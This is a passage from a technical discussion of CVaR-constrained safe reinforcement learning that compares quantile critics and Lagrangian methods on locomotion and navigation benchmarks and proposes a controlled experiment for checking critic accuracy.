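| PointButton1 | 1.2 / 397 | −2.6 / 245 | 7.0 / 242 |
| CarButton1 | −0.7 / 468 | −0.3 / 331 | 4.0 / 419 |
| PointPush1 | −0.1 / 204 | −0.0 / 76 | 0.6 / 396 |

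The first four rows are locomotion tasks, where cost counts the steps on which the robot moves too fast. Other runs on HalfCheetah and Hopper contradict the large benefit these rows seem to show for the quantile critic, especially on those two tasks. In those runs, OQ-SAC's penalty used the mean cost, averaged over all 16 quantiles, instead of the average of the top four. The worst 10% of episodes still had an average cost of 0 on HalfCheetah and 0.5 on Hopper. Return on Hopper rose from 877 to 1,246, though it varied widely between seeds.

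This variant still had a quantile critic, but methods without one could also meet the tail budget. SAC-Lagrangian met it on Ant and Walker2d without any change to its mean-cost target. In single-seed runs with that target lowered to 10 or 5, it also met the budget on HalfCheetah and Hopper, although its return on HalfCheetah was 1,693, compared with 2,868 for OQ-SAC. PPO-Lagrangian, the on-policy method, met the budget on Hopper with a target of 5 and a return of 1,319, but it exceeded the budget on HalfCheetah with every target Tetteh and Fleming tried.

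A comparison with WCSAC looks more favourable to quantiles, but a difference in penalties could explain the result even if the critics were equally accurate. WCSAC models cost with a normal distribution, which may well fit Hopper's costs badly. Its worst 10% of episodes on Hopper had an average cost of 180, against 1.0 for OQ-SAC. However, Tetteh and Fleming gave WCSAC a fixed penalty multiplier of 5 on every locomotion task and gave OQ-SAC a fixed multiplier of 20 to 30, chosen separately for each task.

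### Failure with a correct estimate

On the four navigation tasks in the table, every method exceeded the tail budget by at least a factor of three. An accurate critic could have produced the same outcome, so these results don't show that the tail estimates were inaccurate.

A CVaR limit of 25 at α = 0.1 requires at least 90% of episodes to have a cost of 25 or less. On PointButton1, only 7% of OQ-SAC's test episodes were both safe and high in reward. A perfect critic would estimate a large violation for that policy, but the algorithm would still have to find a better one. On HalfCheetah and Walker2d, by contrast, at least 99.5% of OQ-SAC's test episodes were within the cost limit, with typical returns above 2,900. When an algorithm can reach a policy like that, even a crude penalty may be enough to guide it there.

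A robot that stops pursuing goals isn't necessarily safe, because if it comes to rest in a hazard, it incurs cost at every step it stays there. This would explain how policies with almost no reward had tail costs in the hundreds. It also fits the cost records of the worst navigation episodes, which show cost building up over long stretches rather than in one jump. RAC, the on-policy method with an invertible critic, brought the cost of the worst 10% of episodes under 25 on two navigation tasks, but its reward was negative on both.

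Tetteh and Fleming also varied the number of hazards on PointGoal1 without changing OQ-SAC's settings. With one, four and eight hazards, return stayed near 27, while the average cost of the worst 10% of episodes rose from 41 to 82 to 177. With sixteen, return fell to 6.8 and that average reached 397. The run with two hazards broke the pattern. Its return was zero and 94% of its episodes stayed within budget, but the worst 10% still had an average cost of 116, so the six unsafe episodes must have averaged at least 177.

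These runs used one seed each, and they don't rule out estimation errors, since more hazards also make the cost distribution harder to learn. We would need the critics' predictions to tell the two explanations apart. If a critic predicted a CVaR of 180 for the policy whose tail cost was 177, its estimate was accurate and the policy search failed, whereas a prediction of 30 would suggest an estimation error.

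### The missing experiment

A controlled test would use one on-policy algorithm and change only the source of the CVaR estimate. The estimate affects both the multiplier and the direction of the policy update. Each can use either sampled episodes or the quantile critic, so the test needs four versions. All four should limit the same quantity, such as the CVaR of the undiscounted episode cost at α = 0.1, and train on batches of the same size. A fifth version with only an expected-cost critic would show whether the task needs a tail estimate.

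The limit has to bind. One way to choose it is to train a policy without a constraint, measure its CVaR and set the limit at half that value, then check that the multiplier stays above zero for most of training. The task should also have a known safe policy with high reward, as HalfCheetah does. Otherwise all the versions may fail, as they did on PointGoal1.

To check the critic's accuracy, experimenters could freeze the policy at several points in training and compare the critic's CVaR with the CVaR of the costs from thousands of complete episodes. They should first pool the critic's quantiles over starting states, and use the same discounting and the same randomness in the policy's actions for both estimates. *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* provides a partial model for this check by plotting the gap between predicted and recorded costs throughout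 training. However, it checks only the estimated cost value, and a critic can estimate the mean cost accurately while misestimating the tail.

Thousands of episodes are needed because the critic's errors are small compared with sampling noise. For the exponential cost used earlier, the 32-output critic's bias at α = 0.05 was 0.39. The standard error of the sampled CVaR is about 0.62 with 100 episodes, too large to detect that bias, but about 0.09 with 5,000. At 1,000 steps per episode, 5,000 episodes take five million steps, five times as many as a whole training run in BCPPO. That is feasible in a fast simulator but may explain why the check is rare.

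The batch size should also vary, say from 20 episodes to 500. A learned critic is supposed to help because a small batch contains few tail episodes, so any advantage should be largest at 20 episodes and shrink as the batch grows.
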